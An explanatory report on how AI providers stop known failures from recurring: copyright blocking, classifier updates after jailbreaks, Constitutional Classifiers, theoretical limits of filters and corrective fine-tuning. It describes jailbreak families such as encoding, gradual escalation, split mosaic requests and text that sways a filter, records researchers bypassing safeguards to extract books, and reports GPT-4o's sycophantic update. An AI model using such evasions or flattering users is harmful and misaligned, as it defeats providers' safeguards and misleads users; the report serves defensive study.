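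One simple type of image-matching program shrinks the picture to a grid of grey dots, nine across and eight down. It compares each dot with its neighbour on the right and records a 1 if the left dot is brighter and a 0 otherwise. This gives a 64-digit code. Resizing the picture or saving it at lower quality changes only a few digits, so the program might treat two pictures as copies if their codes differ in ten digits or fewer. Heavy cropping or mirroring changes many more. If the provider raises the limit to catch such copies, the program will also start to treat unrelated pictures as copies.

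Perceptual hashes are useful for finding new uploads of a known picture, so a provider can use them to reject one that a user submits for editing. They are much less useful for a model's own output, because an image model rarely makes the same picture twice. If a user requests another sexual image of the same woman, the pose, light and background will differ, and so will most of the hash. To recognise the new image as a repeat, the provider needs a classifier or a person to judge what it shows.

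### The 2024 copyright takedown benchmark

Wei and colleagues were the first to systematically compare methods for keeping known texts out of a model's answers. In their scenario, a copyright owner gives the provider a blocklist of works after the model's release. The model should then stop producing these works or anything too similar, but it should retain the facts in them, because copyright doesn't protect facts.

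A blocked text can enter an answer in two ways. The model may have memorised it, which the researchers simulated by fine-tuning Llama2-7B-chat on CNN news articles. The software may also find the text in a web search or a database and add it to the prompt, and the model then copies it.

The researchers tested eight methods of three kinds. Two were general preventive measures that did not use the blocklist. One was a system instruction not to reproduce copyrighted material, and the other added random noise to the scores of the most likely tokens.

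Two methods, MemFree and R-CAD, blocked content during decoding. R-CAD retrieves the blocked text that best fits the prompt and runs the model twice for each token, once with that text and once without it. It then lowers the probability of tokens that the blocked text makes more likely.

The other four were forms of unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen the blocked works.

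To measure copying, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a blocked text and compared its continuation with the real one. They used eight measures: two for the longest identical passage, five for near copies and one for similar meaning. They combined these into a win rate, the probability that a method's output is less similar to the real text than that of another randomly chosen method, on a random example and measure.

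They tested retained facts with questions about the blocked articles, scoring how well the words of each answer overlapped with those of the correct answer (the F1 score). Two standard tests measured general ability: MMLU, with multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which rates chat answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for memorised news articles:

| Method | Kind | Win rate | Facts from blocked articles (F1) | MMLU | MT-Bench | Speed |
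|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 19.6% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| System instruction | General prevention | 54.1% | 33.4 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | General prevention | 28.9% | 3.3 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| MemFree | Decoding | 24.8% | 36.2 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | Decoding | 41.7% | 40.5 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | Unlearning | 30.3% | 26.9 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
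| Gradient difference | Unlearning | 64.1% | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| KL minimisation | Unlearning | 61.4% | 16.9 | 17.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimisation | Unlearning | 66.2% | 28.3 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

No method did well on everything. MemFree preserved most of the facts and nearly all the speed, but its win rate was only slightly higher than the unprotected model's. It was much better at shortening identical passages than at preventing near copies, and more of the eight measures concern near copies.

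The three unlearning methods with the highest win rates damaged the model. Preference optimisation lowered its score on facts by about 30% and halved its MT-Bench rating. After gradient difference or KL minimisation, the model scored below the 25% on MMLU that random guessing would achieve, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. A model that writes nonsense doesn't copy anything, so a high win rate alone is not a good reason to choose a method. Unlearning doesn't slow down the finished model, but Wei and colleagues needed a long search for suitable training settings, and they warn that the content may still come back.

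R-CAD almost halved the model's speed. Its perfect score on facts is also misleading, because the test questions did not cause it to retrieve any blocked article. When the researchers made it retrieve the right article each time, the score fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

The system instruction worked surprisingly well for a patch of a few sentences. It made the model refuse more often, though some long copies still appeared. It did worse with a larger model. When the blocked news article was in the prompt, the instruction had a win rate of 59.1% with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.7% for MemFree. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the instruction's win rate fell to 28.4% and MemFree's rose to 62.8%. A provider therefore can't assume that a patch that worked on one model will work as well on another.

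These numbers rank the methods but do not measure how much copying remained, and the 2023 models are weak by current standards. Researchers have continued to use the benchmark, including for *SCOPE*, a 2025 method that changes a model's internal representations.

### Rewriting copied passages

A method can reduce copying on average and still let through one very long quotation, which may be enough for a lawsuit. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a filter designed for this worst case. A Bloom filter finds every passage of at least 25 characters that also occurs in the protected texts, ignoring differences in spaces, punctuation and capital letters. If a copied passage is too long, a second language model receives a list of the quotations and rewrites the whole answer. The system repeats this process a limited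 number of times and can refuse to answer if a long quotation remains.

The researchers tested BloomScrub on a Llama-3.1-8B model that they had fine-tuned on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. Without BloomScrub, about 20% of the model's answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. With it, practically none did, though 10.9% contained one of more than 50 characters. This figure fell to zero when the system was allowed to refuse. Without refusals, the model's score on factual questions hardly changed (47.8% instead of 47.9%), but refusals lowered the average relevance of the answers from 2.9 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

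The longest passage that the unprotected model copied from the article it was continuing was 542 characters long. MemFree reduced this to 73 and BloomScrub to 54, while a system instruction left it at 542. On a second collection, of CNN articles, the longest copied passage was 575 characters with the instruction and 314 without it. The instruction had reduced average copying in both collections, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case.

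Rewriting also avoids some of the damage that MemFree does. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, MemFree removed the ending of one word in a weather report and added a stray space, leaving a clumsy sentence that was still almost entirely copied. BloomScrub can also leave a long name intact when no other wording exists. For example, the name of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is over 50 characters long, so a strict filter would block it.

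A blocklist can be incomplete, because a provider may not know every protected text in its training data. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by keeping a model's answers close to those of a small "safe" model trained only on text with permissive licences. A safe model that was not trained on a novel is unlikely to generate a long passage from it. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and a safe one. Some of the gap remained even in the best case, whereas a blocklist with refusals can rule out long exact quotations completely.

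### Books in the output of public models

Laboratory results don't show how well companies' own safeguards work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in public use between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They measured how much of a book they could recover, counting only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered:

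| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words.

This book was an extreme case. The researchers tried thirteen books, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude produced more than 94% of four books, two of them still under copyright. Each figure comes from a single run, usually the most successful one, and the settings differed from model to model, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Companies have since replaced the models tested.

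The results still cast doubt on the view that known text is easy to block. A filter for one novel needs only a few hundred kilobytes, and *Harry Potter* is well known to be under copyright. Google had a guardrail against reciting protected works, which sometimes interrupted Gemini's output, but Gemini still produced most of the book. Ahmed and colleagues informed the companies in September 2025, and three months later their procedure still worked on some of the systems. The study shows that a matching technique's success in a research paper is no evidence that a public service uses it well. It can't show whether the companies' filters lacked the books, used loose settings or failed for another reason.

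### Which repeats can matching prevent?

If "again" means exact repetition, its narrowest sense, matching can fully prevent it. A provider can guarantee that a stored passage above a set length will not appear, as long as every route to the model goes through the filter. ChatGPT's name block did not meet this condition, because it did not cover OpenAI's services for developers.

A filter can also prevent many near copies if it ignores trivial differences and the system rewrites the matches it finds, though copies with a change every few words will still pass. For song lyrics, this may be good enough in everyday use, because users who ask for a song usually want the original words. But a filter wouldn't address the Munich court's finding about the model itself.

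Matching can't catch the same content in new words, except where a provider blocks a name and accepts that harmless uses of it are blocked too. Other methods also have trouble with reworded content. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on five classic novels and tested three defences, none of them an n-gram filter. Each defence had to stop the model from continuing a passage word for word or retelling an event closely, but still let it answer short factual questions, such as who Jonathan Harker is in *Dracula*.

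Without protection, the model reproduced 26% of the original passages on average. A decoding method that penalises tokens favoured by a specialist model of the books reduced this to only 19–20%. Training the model to prefer refusals over copying reduced it to 0.2%, but 58% of its answers to the factual questions then fell into repetitive loops. With a Mistral model, 10–14% of answers did so.

The best defence against close retellings was a classifier that reads the model's internal activity before the model answers. With it in place, only one of 200 answers was suspiciously similar in meaning to the book, but mainly because the classifier blocked 84% of the questions about the story. Many of these were questions a student might ask, such as a request to describe Harker's first meeting with Dracula, and answering them with a summary may be lawful. Alshehyari and colleagues treat their similarity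 score as a warning sign, not as a legal test.

On the widest reading, which covers other content of the same kind, the provider has no stored text to compare with the new output. If the chatbot invents a conviction for the councillor's neighbour, no stored text contains his name or the supposed crime, so a matching filter will let the accusation through however well it works.

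## Can a filter learn a whole class of failures from a few examples?

A matching filter catches only text that it has stored. A classifier can also catch new wordings, because it is trained on many examples of what to block and what to allow. After an incident, however, the provider may have only one example, and a classifier trained on it may learn little more than to block that request. Providers therefore use a language model to generate many more examples from that one before they retrain the classifier.

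### How a provider updates a classifier

To update the classifier, engineers give a language model the request that got through and ask it for variants that use the same approach with different wording or for a different harmful purpose. They label the variants "block", add a similar number of ordinary requests labelled "allow", and train the classifier on both. Without the ordinary requests, the classifier could get a perfect training score by blocking everything.

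The engineers then choose the blocking threshold. The classifier gives each request x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the request if the score is above a threshold t. Retraining shifts all the scores, so the old threshold may now block far too much or too little. The engineers reset t so that

share of harmless requests with s(x) > t = α

where α is the refusal rate before the update. If α is 0.1% and they have a sample of 10,000 harmless requests, they sort the scores and place t between the tenth and the eleventh highest, so that the filter blocks exactly ten. This step also makes the attack success rates before and after the update comparable.

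The procedure suits an input filter when the request itself is harmful. It works less well in the case of the falsely accused town councillor, because "Has she ever been in trouble with the law?" is a legitimate question and only the answer is wrong. The provider would instead have to train an output filter on variants of the accusation.

### The Rapid Response benchmark

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well such updates work against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Attackers had publicly broken even advanced defences within hours of release, so the researchers looked for ways to repair a defence quickly after the first successful attacks. They used six families of attack:

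- rewriting a request repeatedly with the help of another model until it works
- hiding it inside another task, such as completing a document
- telling the model to relax its rules and merely add a warning
- filling a very long prompt with examples of a model complying
- approaching the forbidden subject gradually over several turns
- writing the request in code

For each family, the researchers also kept a variant out of the updated filter's training, such as one that used a different code. The training examples, the test of the same attacks and the test of the variants each used a separate set of 100 harmful requests, so even the test of the same attacks combined a technique from training with new requests.

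The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind Llama Guard 2, an input filter from Meta. Another Llama model generated 1,000 variants from one successful example per attack family, by summarising the example's strategy and then applying it to a different harmful request. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material:

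| Method | What the update changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained filter | The weights of the input filter | Best on the same attacks and on variants |
| Pattern matching | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks | Strong on the same attacks, clearly weaker on variants |
| Embedding classifier | A small statistical model sorts numerical summaries of the prompts | Also clearly weaker on variants |
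| Examples for the filter | The filter receives the five most similar known attacks with each request | Lost less of its effect on variants |
| Added reminder | The software appends a reminder of the model's principles to the request | Sometimes did better on variants than on the same attacks |

With one example per family, the retrained filter cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on the same attacks and by 93.6% on the variants, which had changed details. The share of the original success rate that remained was about sixteen times as large for the variants (6.4%) as for the same attacks (0.4%).

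Pattern matching reduced the success of the same attacks more than fifteenfold after a single example. It did worse on the variants, probably because its patterns, though more flexible than n-grams, still depend on particular words or symbols.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat requests, though the retrained filter did so only slightly. Peng and colleagues caution that Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, so part of its good result may come from its first exposure to that kind of traffic. A provider can get the same benefit by training the filter on its own users' harmless requests, if its privacy rules allow it.

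### How much the generated variants help

The researchers also retrained the filter without generated variants, repeating the one observed attack until the training set was equally large. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when the filter was trained on 1,000 variants per family. The filter therefore learned something from the single example, but training on variants prevented most of the attacks that still succeeded.

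Using a better model to write the variants helped less consistently. Attack success against the retrained filter was about 40% lower with the strongest model Peng and colleagues tried than with the weakest, but not every step up in ability brought an improvement. Adding more variants roughly halved attack success against pattern matching and the embedding classifier, but hardly helped the added reminder.

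Some variants lose the harmful purpose. In one example, the model was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but instead wrote one for a household device to warn neighbours in an emergency. Training the filter on such a request with the label "block" teaches it to refuse harmless questions. Resetting the threshold keeps the average refusal rate constant but does not ensure that the filter treats this kind of question correctly.

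Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a similar problem when it tried the method on its own filters. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test with about 16,000 prompts that people had written to break an earlier filter. The company generated variants of the older half, trained a new filter on them, and tested it on the more recent half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the new filter wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce this effect.

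Splitting the prompts by date resembles a provider's real situation, since a patch has to handle requests that come after it. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old filter, not the updated one. The test shows that the update covered much of what they tried, but it doesn't show what they would have tried next if their attacks had stopped working.

### When a quick repair is not enough

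Peng and colleagues name several conditions for relying on this method. One is that the provider has to notice an attack before a filter can learn from it. Their experiments assume that the provider can recognise harmful answers after users have received them. Providers can search past conversations with slower, more accurate classifiers, or pay people to report weaknesses. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many questions about dangerous weapons. Government specialists also help. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and repair weaknesses.

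Learning from failures also requires that a single failure be tolerable. If the model repeats a swear word, the provider can collect the example and improve the filter. But fixing the filter afterwards is too late if one answer could enable a serious attack, or if the model generates a sexual image of a real person, because the first image already harms the victim.

Attackers who know how the update works may also design requests that exploit it. The six families and their variants were fixed in advance, so nobody in the experiment studied the repaired filter to find a way around it. If the filter is a language model, text in a request can also influence how the filter judges that request. For one family, the original Llama Guard stopped every attempt until Peng and colleagues included such text in their requests.

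### Starting from written rules

A provider that can describe the forbidden class in advance doesn't have to wait for an incident. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid content such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, but permit similar, harmless content such as high-school chemistry.

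A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category. Software translates them, paraphrases them or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train an input filter and an output filter on this material and on harmless text from contractors. To cover another kind of content, they can add a rule and generate more examples.

The output filter estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop the answer partway through, so a chat service can display text as the model writes it. In one test, a programming error in the software around the filter let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had correctly flagged an answer.

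Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype (red-teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a public service.

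Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. They ran automated tests with attack techniques that they had kept out of the training data. Claude's safety training alone stopped 14% of these attempts, and adding the filters raised this to over 95%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions. The filters also increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

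People eventually got past a filter of this kind. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in February 2025 in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get eight questions about chemical weapons answered. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had obtained all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the filter unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have used the first successful attacks as training examples for an update.

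### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed a weakness in separate input and output filters. An attacker could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer in a way that made sense only alongside the request. These methods also made the model less useful. With one, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3%, but with another it fell only to 49%.

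Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore trained an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It used 50% more computing time than the previous pair of filters because it checked the whole conversation. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the traffic.

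The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces while writing. At each token, the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of internal numbers, w the list of weights and b a constant. A high z means the exchange is probably harmful. The probe averages its results over neighbouring tokens, so that one unusual word doesn't stop an answer. Some harmful conversations begin harmlessly, but the label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange. The training therefore gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm and very little to a harmless opening.

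If the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, so the classifier's score has made a block less likely. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

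The savings depend on how often the larger classifier runs. If it uses one unit of compute per exchange and the small classifier uses a third of a unit, the earlier two-stage system uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. The probe uses almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, so the probe-based system averages about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

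For each system, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
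| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate in the original study. The previous-generation filters in the post's table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

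The evidence on security is weaker. The vulnerability rate fell from about 0.019 per thousand queries with the separate filters to 0.005 with the final system, but the second figure is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the final system had been no safer than the separate filters, that many queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers' skill and the rewards also varied between tests.

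In about 1,700 hours of testing, no participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the paid programme had not found one for the two-stage system without a probe either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Failing to find an attack in a limited test therefore does not prove that none exists.

### How quickly companies close a reported gap

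In a 2025 test, Anthropic created an updated classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in another one to two hours. Putting it into service could take days. The company's plan allows one to ten days for many repairs and weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a similar target of days to weeks, depending on severity.

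These plans and test results do not show how long each repair took. Anthropic expected publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The upper end of that range is 73 days a year, though the company also expected most attacks to make the model's answers less useful.

OpenAI has reported fixing a different kind of problem faster, within one business day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had combined ordinary software flaws with hidden instructions to an AI agent, in an attack that succeeded about half the time. This case gives little indication of how long a content filter would take, because closing a software flaw does not require a classifier to recognise new wordings. OpenAI also aims to acknowledge reports of technical vulnerabilities within three business days, but that policy excludes jailbreaks and other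 failures of model behaviour.

Even Anthropic's slower estimates for ordinary filter updates are well within the three-month limit in China's draft rule, but a filter update alone would not have satisfied the rule.

### What theory says about perfect filters

Better training may never produce a filter without gaps. *LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes syntactic censorship, which concerns the form of a text, from semantic censorship, which concerns its meaning. It argues that perfect semantic censorship of a model's output is impossible, partly because the model follows users' instructions. For example, a user can ask for the answer in a code that the filter may be unable to read.

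The paper also argues that judging meaning can be undecidable, which means that no program can give the right verdict in every case. For example, suppose a filter must block any program that would ever delete a user's files. To be right every time, it would have to predict what every possible program will eventually do, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can do this.

Users can also get around a filter by splitting a request, which the paper calls mosaic prompting. A user asks for several pieces of information and combines them into something forbidden. Each piece is permissible alone, so a filter that checks one answer at a time should pass them all. Checking the whole conversation helps, but the user can spread the questions over several accounts or services.

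*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) examines filters that sit outside the model and can't inspect its internal workings. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it identifies severe computational obstacles to filtering both prompts and answers when the filter has less computing power than the model. For example, a harmful request can be hidden in a mathematical puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't, so the filter can't distinguish that puzzle from a harmless one.

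This concern is realistic because providers choose small filters to save money. For example, the larger classifier in Anthropic's 2026 system is based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and guards the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe falls outside the paper's assumption because it uses the model's internal numbers. That removes one obstacle to a better filter, but the probe may still miss some attacks.

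A filter can also block messages it can't decipher. Sharma and colleagues trained their input filter to do this by stopping attempts to set up coded communication. Such a filter will also block some harmless puzzles and encoded texts. The theoretical results don't rule this out, because they concern filters that must correctly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not filters that may block both.

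### Filtering one known failure

The impossibility results rule out a guarantee that no user will ever get around a general filter. The repeat rate depends on how often ordinary requests get around it, which these results don't establish. Ordinary requests, such as a resident's plain-English question about the councillor, aren't hidden in cryptographic puzzles.

A false claim about one person is also much narrower than "harmful content". The provider already knows the claim and that it is false, so the filter only has to recognise it in an answer. Mosaic prompting matters less here than for weapons, where someone who collects pieces of a design may gain knowledge that they didn't have before. Someone who has a chatbot write a story about a corrupt official and then inserts the councillor's name knows that the accusation is invented.

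The filter still has to distinguish the false claim "She went to prison for bribery" from the correction "She never went to prison for bribery" and from news reports, which may quote the claim to explain why she complained. The training set would need many examples of such denials and reports, or the filter could block answers that would clear her name. None of the experiments by Peng, Sharma, Cunningham and their colleagues measured how well a filter makes this distinction.

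Many narrow filters can also add up to a broad one. If a provider gave each of 100 known failures its own filter, and each filter wrongly blocked a different 0.05% of harmless requests, the service would refuse 5% of them. At a million harmless requests a day, that is 50,000 refusals, compared with 500 for a single filter. One shared classifier with a fixed refusal rate avoids this growth, but every new class of failure then has to share the same small allowance of wrongful blocks. The provider also has to retest the older failures after each update, since the new threshold may let some of them back through.

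## How is a model retrained to correct a known failure, and how long does it take?

An output filter hides the false accusation against the town councillor, but the model can still generate it. Corrective fine-tuning changes the model so that it is less likely to generate the accusation. In published experiments with small models, the training takes minutes or hours. Preparing the examples and testing the new version probably take most of the time in a real repair.

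### From a report to a new version

Engineers first try to reproduce the failure. They send the reported prompt and several rewordings to the same version of the model, with the same system instructions, and count how often the accusation appears. If it appears in 2% of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 tries is 87%. They also check where the accusation comes from. If the chatbot copied it from a web page that the software added to the prompt, retraining may be the wrong remedy.

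They then decide whether the repair should cover only the claim about bribery, any invented crime by the councillor, or invented crimes by anyone. They also decide what the model should answer instead. Refusing to discuss the councillor at all would be as blunt as blocking her name. A better answer to "Has she ever been in trouble with the law?" would be that the model has no information about any conviction.

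Staff or a language model writes many versions of the question for the training set and pairs each with a preferred answer. The set also needs similar prompts with a different correct answer, such as questions about a politician who did go to prison. Otherwise the model may learn to deny every conviction. The engineers keep some prompts out of training to use for testing.

They also mix in ordinary conversations, because training only on questions about the councillor could make the model worse at unrelated tasks, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

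After training, engineers run regression tests on the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks for ChatGPT updates. Automated tests cover mathematics, programming, conversation and safety, and experienced staff try out the model by hand. The company then releases the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Starting with a small group limits the damage if the tests have missed something. For a corrective update, engineers would also test the reported prompt, the rewordings they had held back from training, and failures they had fixed earlier.

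The checks can miss a failure that nobody has written a test for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automated tests, and the users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured this sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release. A corrective update carries the same risk, especially if the provider bundles it with other changes.

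### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to train on the new examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate the preferred answers. For a prompt x and a preferred answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the training software calculates the loss

L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the preferred answer. The software adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss.

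Suppose the preferred answer is "I know of no conviction", and each word is one token. Before training, the model gives the five words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product, the probability of the whole answer, is 0.36%, and the loss is 5.6. If training raises the five probabilities to 0.6, 0.7, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability rises to about 29% and the loss falls to 1.2.

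This calculation doesn't include the false accusation. The accusation becomes less likely only if probability shifts from it to the preferred answer. In the example, the model still gives some other answer 71% of the time, and that answer may be the accusation.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one (y_w, for "winner") and a rejected one (y_l, for "loser"). The flagged output can serve as the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is

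L_DPO = −log σ(β · r)

r = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model made before this training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Engineers choose β to set how strongly the comparison with the original model counts.

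For the question about the councillor's legal troubles, the preferred answer is again "I know of no conviction", and the rejected answer is "She went to prison for bribery". At the start, both fractions are 1, so r is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and divides the probability of the rejected answer by eight. Then r is log 2 + log 8, or about 2.8. With β set to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.56.

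A weakness of the formula is that it depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred answer became half as likely and the accusation 32 times less likely, r would be the same. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, which could be nonsense or a different accusation.

This may help explain a result from 2025. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues) tested both methods against toxic language. SFT alone kept the text fluent but left it almost as toxic as before. DPO alone reduced toxicity, but text quality collapsed. SFT followed by DPO made the text much less toxic while keeping it fluent.

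DPO also depends on clear examples. Arif and colleagues kept a pair of answers only if the preferred one was acceptable in itself and clearly less toxic than the rejected one. Without the first condition, a model could learn to prefer a mild insult to a severe one.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model writes several answers, software scores them for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can cover more situations than a fixed set of pairs, but the sycophantic update shows that a poorly chosen score can make the model worse.

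### Low-rank adapters

Both losses can train every weight in the model, but engineers often freeze the original weights and train a small addition instead. The most common kind is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a frozen matrix W, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The adapter can therefore make only a limited range of changes, but these are often enough to alter a model's behaviour. Engineers can keep the adapter as a separate file and remove it if the repair goes wrong, or add BA to W permanently so it doesn't slow the model down.

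### A learned prefix as a patch

Arif and colleagues used an even smaller addition. Language models turn each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers put 50 extra lists, called "virtual tokens", in front of every prompt and trained only the numbers in them. Virtual tokens work somewhat like a system instruction but don't have to correspond to real words. For Llama-2-7B, they contain about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size.

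The training needs a safer reference model, separate from the frozen copy used in the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO). The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the patched model to imitate the safer model's answers. The second stage, DPO, trains it to prefer those answers over the original model's.

To test the method on toxic language, the researchers used prompts known to lead to insults and obscenities, and had each model continue every prompt 25 times. The following table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation:

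| Model | Unpatched | Written safety instruction | Learned prefix | Safer reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The prefix worked much better than a short written instruction. For two models, it also did better than the safer model whose answers it was trained on, probably because the researchers chose the least toxic of those answers. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in a separate experiment by Arif and colleagues, Llama-2-7B with a toxicity prefix still produced toxic text for 43% of the prompts.

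For gender bias, the researchers counted how many generated sentences contained words such as "he" or "she". The patch reduced the share from about 30% to 1% or less in all three models tested. The researchers also measured whether the model gave male or female pronouns a higher probability as the next word, on a scale where 0 means no preference. In Vicuna-13B, the patch removed the gendered words from the text but lowered this figure only from 0.45 to 0.43.

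As a side effect, the patched Vicuna-7B ignored details in the prompt in two published examples. It was asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, and it described both as a sociable person who enjoys travelling. The text was fluent and free of gendered words.

On harmful requests, the prefix reduced the attack success rate from 68–70% to zero in all three models, while a written instruction reduced it only to 28–57%. The unpatched models were easy to improve because the researchers had first fine-tuned them in a way that made them more compliant. The researchers judged the patch by its attack success rate and the fluency of the text, neither of which would show whether a model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

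### What the smaller patch saves

A rank-16 adapter trained on the same toxicity data reduced the toxicity score by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. The adapter had 40 million trainable parameters, about 200 times as many as the prefix, but took only 2.3 hours to train, compared with 1.7 for the prefix. The model took 24% longer to run with the adapter and 2.5% longer with the prefix, though merging the adapter into the model's weights would remove its extra running time.

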